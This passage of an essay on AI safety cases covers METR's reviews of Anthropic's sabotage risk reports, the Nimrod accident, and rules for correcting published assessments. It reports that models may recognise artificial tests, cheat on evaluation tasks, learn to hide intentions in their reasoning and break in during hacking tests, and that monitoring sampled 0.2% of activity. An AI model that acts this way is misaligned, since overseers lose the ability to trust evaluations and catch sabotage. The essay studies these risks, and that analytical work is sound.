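Then an engineer discovers that the harness stopped most runs too early, and that the model can really solve 50 of the 100 tasks. Claim 1 falls at once. Claim 2 looks unharmed, because there is nothing wrong with Test B. But an attempt now has a 10% chance of succeeding without a flag, so the attacker wins in

10 ÷ (10 + 80) = 11% of cases.

A company that withdrew claim 1 but kept the old figure for claim 2 would underestimate this risk by a factor of more than four. This mistake is easy to make if the safety case lists each test only under the claim it was designed for. The company also needs an index that lists every claim that uses each piece of evidence, and a reviewer can ask to see it.

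### What the Nimrod's advisers did not check

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a compartment next to one of the tanks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before. The ministry had also hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser.

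Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it listed "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports or checking whether BAE Systems had rated the risks properly and backed its ratings with evidence. Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a common belief among those involved that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for some thirty years, which led them to treat the safety case as paperwork.

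Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, thinks the problem lies partly in the safety case method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

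Defenders of safety cases reply that any method can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics definite claims to attack. Some have also changed the method in response. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks writers to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and call them "risk cases". The defenders' reply is sound but incomplete. A list of defeaters written by the people who want approval may be as one-sided as the argument, and definite claims only help if critics read the report. The Nimrod case supports Leveson's point about bias, but it also supports her opponents' view that written claims give critics something to attack, since a reviewer who had read the documents would have found plenty to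 object to.

### Questions that changed Anthropic's answers

METR's reviews consist largely of objections. For each important claim, METR judges whether the reasoning supports it, whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly, and whether METR agrees. It grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical one probably would.

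The first risk report, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might spoil safety research or plant weaknesses in code. The report concluded that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. After more than two months of exchanges with Anthropic, METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

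One of those exchanges uncovered an error. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, because a developer that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the draft could not have found the error, because the draft was consistent with Anthropic's first answer.

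METR had to take other answers largely on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistency, though a single interview gives at most mild reassurance.

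### Weak evidence for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections. One was that the report gave little evidence of what the model could not do. The other concerned the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal harmful goals. METR thought the model might recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour, such as cheating on METR's tasks, that made it suspect the assessment had missed other things.

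That assessment is a real counterpart of Test A. METR found that three of the eight arguments relied on it. These were the arguments about the model quietly doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. If the assessment was not sensitive enough, all three arguments are weaker. METR only "mostly" agreed with these three and fully agreed with the other five.

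METR also learned privately of faults in some of Anthropic's experiments, which measured whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the published scores were probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both adjustments are right, because an error that exaggerates a danger is still evidence about how carefully Anthropic ran its other experiments.

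### The survey of 16 employees

Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

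The survey supported claims in two documents, the sabotage report and the section on automated research in Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, it objected that following up only on the worrying answers might have pressured the employees who gave them, but it accepted that all five had changed their minds. While METR was reviewing the general risk report, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR had repeated the wrong count in March. It could have counted the answers itself if it had received them individually, including the follow-ups.

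The questionnaire was a bigger problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous no, even though 40% is far from a very low risk. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in, and a table heading referred to abilities the company did not expect to see. METR thought this framing might make reassuring answers somewhat more likely. It recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage, along with using neutral wording and a larger sample.

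METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not fully automate AI research, the risk was low. But research could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have covered that case, because the risk depends on how much research speeds up.

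METR judged that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested the same and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, but it is better evidence. A rare fire may not have happened yet, whereas an ability that many thousands of users want is likely to be noticed soon after release, unless the model hides it. But nobody had months of public use to rely on when Anthropic released the model, so the decision rested on the weaker evidence. Anthropic can't rely on this record for the next model either, if that model is much more capable.

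### Reviewing the original and the corrected version

Anthropic revised its sabotage report after reading METR's draft comments. METR then published two reviews, one of the version it had received on 11 February and one of the 3 March version, and listed the objections it had dropped between them. It did the same for the section on automated research. METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original version in both cases.

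With only a single review of the final text, readers would not have seen the errors that the outsiders caught and could not have judged how reliable the company's first drafts are. They need to know this because many AI safety claims never get outside review. Keeping both versions serves the same purpose as keeping the old score next to the corrected one.

The two versions also show which objections a developer can settle quickly.

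| Objection | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The sabotage report considered only one stage of training as a source of harmful goals | METR dropped it after the revision |
| The sabotage report did not state clearly which abilities sabotage would require | METR dropped it as a separate issue, but still found too few testable predictions |
| The alignment assessment may not be sensitive enough | Remained |
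| The main limit on the model's abilities came from a small survey | Remained |
| The research section counted a missing answer as a no | METR expected a correction |
| The research section left out the word "modest" when describing the survey question | METR expected a correction |
| The survey's lowest answer was "below 50%" | Remained |

METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues from its second review of the sabotage report. In the 2025 pilot, the count had fallen from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor, although some of the final issues were new. Such counts make the improvement look larger than it was, because Anthropic could resolve many objections by adding a sentence or sharing a fact, while most of those that called for a new experiment or survey remained.

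METR expected the last two corrections in the table but had not confirmed them when it wrote its reviews. It finished both reviews of the research section on 27 April, and wrote the second on the assumption that Anthropic would make certain changes. METR (2026) expected the public version to include them and promised another review if it differed in ways that mattered. Only a later edition of the risk report could confirm that Anthropic made the changes.

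Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the 2026 reviews. It used its editorial control lightly. METR reworded its description of one minor issue because it revealed too much about training, and nothing was removed from the review of the research section. Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Still, a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to publish is not fully independent, and METR wants to limit the developer's control to confidential details.

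### The path that the February report left out

METR did not examine the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February risk report, and those sections contained the worst known error. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported, citing Anthropic's August risk report, that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a less skilled attacker.

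In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. The August report retroactively raised that rating to low. In the February argument, Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out of its list of places where someone could misuse a model. A reader could have checked every sentence about the classifiers and found it true of the places on the list. Reviewers catch omissions like this less often than other kinds of error.

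The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were supposed to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

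The search found nothing serious, which is somewhat reassuring about what happened. But the published account doesn't estimate how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 would miss, and a skilled attacker would avoid alarming words. Raising the rating was still right, because it concerns what could have happened, and for eleven months somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor. Anthropic also concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

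According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report also raised the risk rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from very low to low, this time because of the incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. Raising the rating for that reason applies the idea that a low estimate can't be more trustworthy than the argument behind it.

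The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with that step but doubted several of the arguments. One was that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch a model that behaved badly. As he pointed out, the company noticed the break-ins during its hacking tests only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that all of the incidents happened in an area where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the activity. If the sample was random, the chance that it included any of the six runs from the first search was

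1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%.

So the lack of alerts from the monitor was almost no evidence that nothing had gone wrong. thezvi also notes, as Anthropic acknowledges, that much of Anthropic's argument assumes the models have little ability to do harm covertly. If that assumption is false, many of its other claims fail too.

### The access a reviewer needs

Reviewers can only find the errors that their access allows them to find.

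| What the reviewer does | Access needed | An error this could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the argument | The full text and staff who answer questions | Treating full automation as the only danger |
| Recomputes results | Individual answers, transcripts and scoring programs | The miscounted survey answer |
| Reruns tests | The exact model, harness and filter settings, with enough computing time | The faulty experiments on hidden side tasks |
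| Looks for omissions | A list of everyone who can reach the models and by what route, with logs and staff interviews | The contractors' unfiltered conversations |

METR did mostly the first of these for Anthropic's reports, supplemented by its own tests of the models. It read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report and confirmed that they had little influence on the report's conclusions. Outsiders can't check this themselves, so the review is useful even when it finds no problems. METR has had deeper access in other work. According to the same blog post, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is METR's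 own assessment rather than a commentary on a company's.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for such differences in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels grade how far people can trust an audit's result, not how safe the model is. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. Access and scope increase with each level. At level 4, checking is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. They propose level 1 as a starting point for leading developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. The higher levels depend on technical methods that do not fully exist yet.

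METR's reviews of the risk reports would fall near the bottom of this scale. A label saying so would help readers, who might otherwise assume that "externally reviewed" means somebody recalculated the numbers. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose approval would have fallen below level 1 on a scale that recorded what the adviser had read. Companies could come to treat a level as a credential and buy the cheapest one. The levels also don't remove the bias that worries Leveson, since a reviewer with full access can still set out to confirm what the company says.

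A reviewer with wide access to a developer's records may not be independent. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft section of the August report. After 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms: that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a system for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely from the public text. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address the first two. The model could search far more material than METR had seen, but it is Anthropic's product and was assessing the safety of models like itself. A sensible next step after such a review would be to give its findings and the underlying records to an outsider who can check them.

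### Duties to correct a published assessment

An error that a reviewer finds after publication is corrected only if someone is required to correct it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, comes closest to such a requirement. Signatories must update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Those grounds can include a serious incident or a discovery that earlier tests were unreliable. The updated report must include a log of what changed and why. The update is due within a reasonable time, and the most capable models also need one at least every six months, with some exceptions.

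The six-month deadline applies only to routine updates. After a specific error, the developer decides what is reasonable and whether the damage to its argument is "material". American reactor owners don't have this discretion, because their rule sets the threshold for an urgent report at an error of 50 °F.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and to publish a material change to their safety framework within 30 days. Neither deadline covers a bug that made an old dangerous-capability score too low. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might oblige a company to stop repeating a figure it knows is wrong.

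Illinois's audit law relies on outside checks, which make errors more likely to be found, but the duty to correct an error is separate from the duty to look for it. If an auditor finds that a survey was miscounted, the benefit depends on whether, and how soon, the developer must publish the right count and reconsider the release.

Company policies can go further than the law, but companies can also rewrite them. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a known error should not stand for much longer than that. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to thezvi, it had not requested a review of the August report. That report's disclosures about the February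 report were a good reason to request one.

### Why AI has no agreed margin

Neither the EU code nor Anthropic's ratings quantify a significant error. Anthropic moved two ratings from "very low" to "low", and nobody outside the company can tell whether that means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk. For most dangers, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, but it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

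It does contain one threshold that allows a calculation. Anthropic would treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, AI systems improved at twice the normal rate. The policy's example is a normal year in which bigger computers and better methods together have the effect of 9 times as much computation. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. The rate for any year is therefore

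rate = log(growth in that year) ÷ log(9).

If growth was 27-fold, the rate is 1.5 and the margin to the limit of 2 is 0.5. If an analyst then finds a mistake and corrects the growth to 40-fold, the rate rises to 1.68 and the margin shrinks to 0.32. A rule could require a report within 30 days for any correction that changes the rate by more than 0.1.

Even here the margin would be hard to defend, because a margin is only useful if it is larger than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR could not verify Anthropic's earlier estimates of this kind of growth, and the normal rate is itself an estimate. If the normal rate were 12-fold instead of 9-fold, the corrected rate would be 1.48 instead of 1.68, a larger change than the mistake made. The policy also requires a judgement about whether AI caused the acceleration.

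Reactor engineers could set their limit at 2,200 °F because they had heated cladding until it became brittle. AI evaluators have no comparable experiments showing the score at which a model begins to cause real harm, and running them would be dangerous. AI limits have also changed. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, in Anthropic's judgement, its models may already give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new definition. The change may be reasonable, since the old wording was vague, but the same finding could have crossed the old threshold, so a margin calculated before the change no longer applies.

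Until there are firmer limits, a reporting rule could be based on the structure of the safety case. A developer would have to report any error that removes or weakens the support for a claim, whether the error raised or lowered the score, and list every other claim that uses the same evidence. In the invented example, this rule would have drawn attention to claim 2 as soon as the engineer found the fault in Test A.
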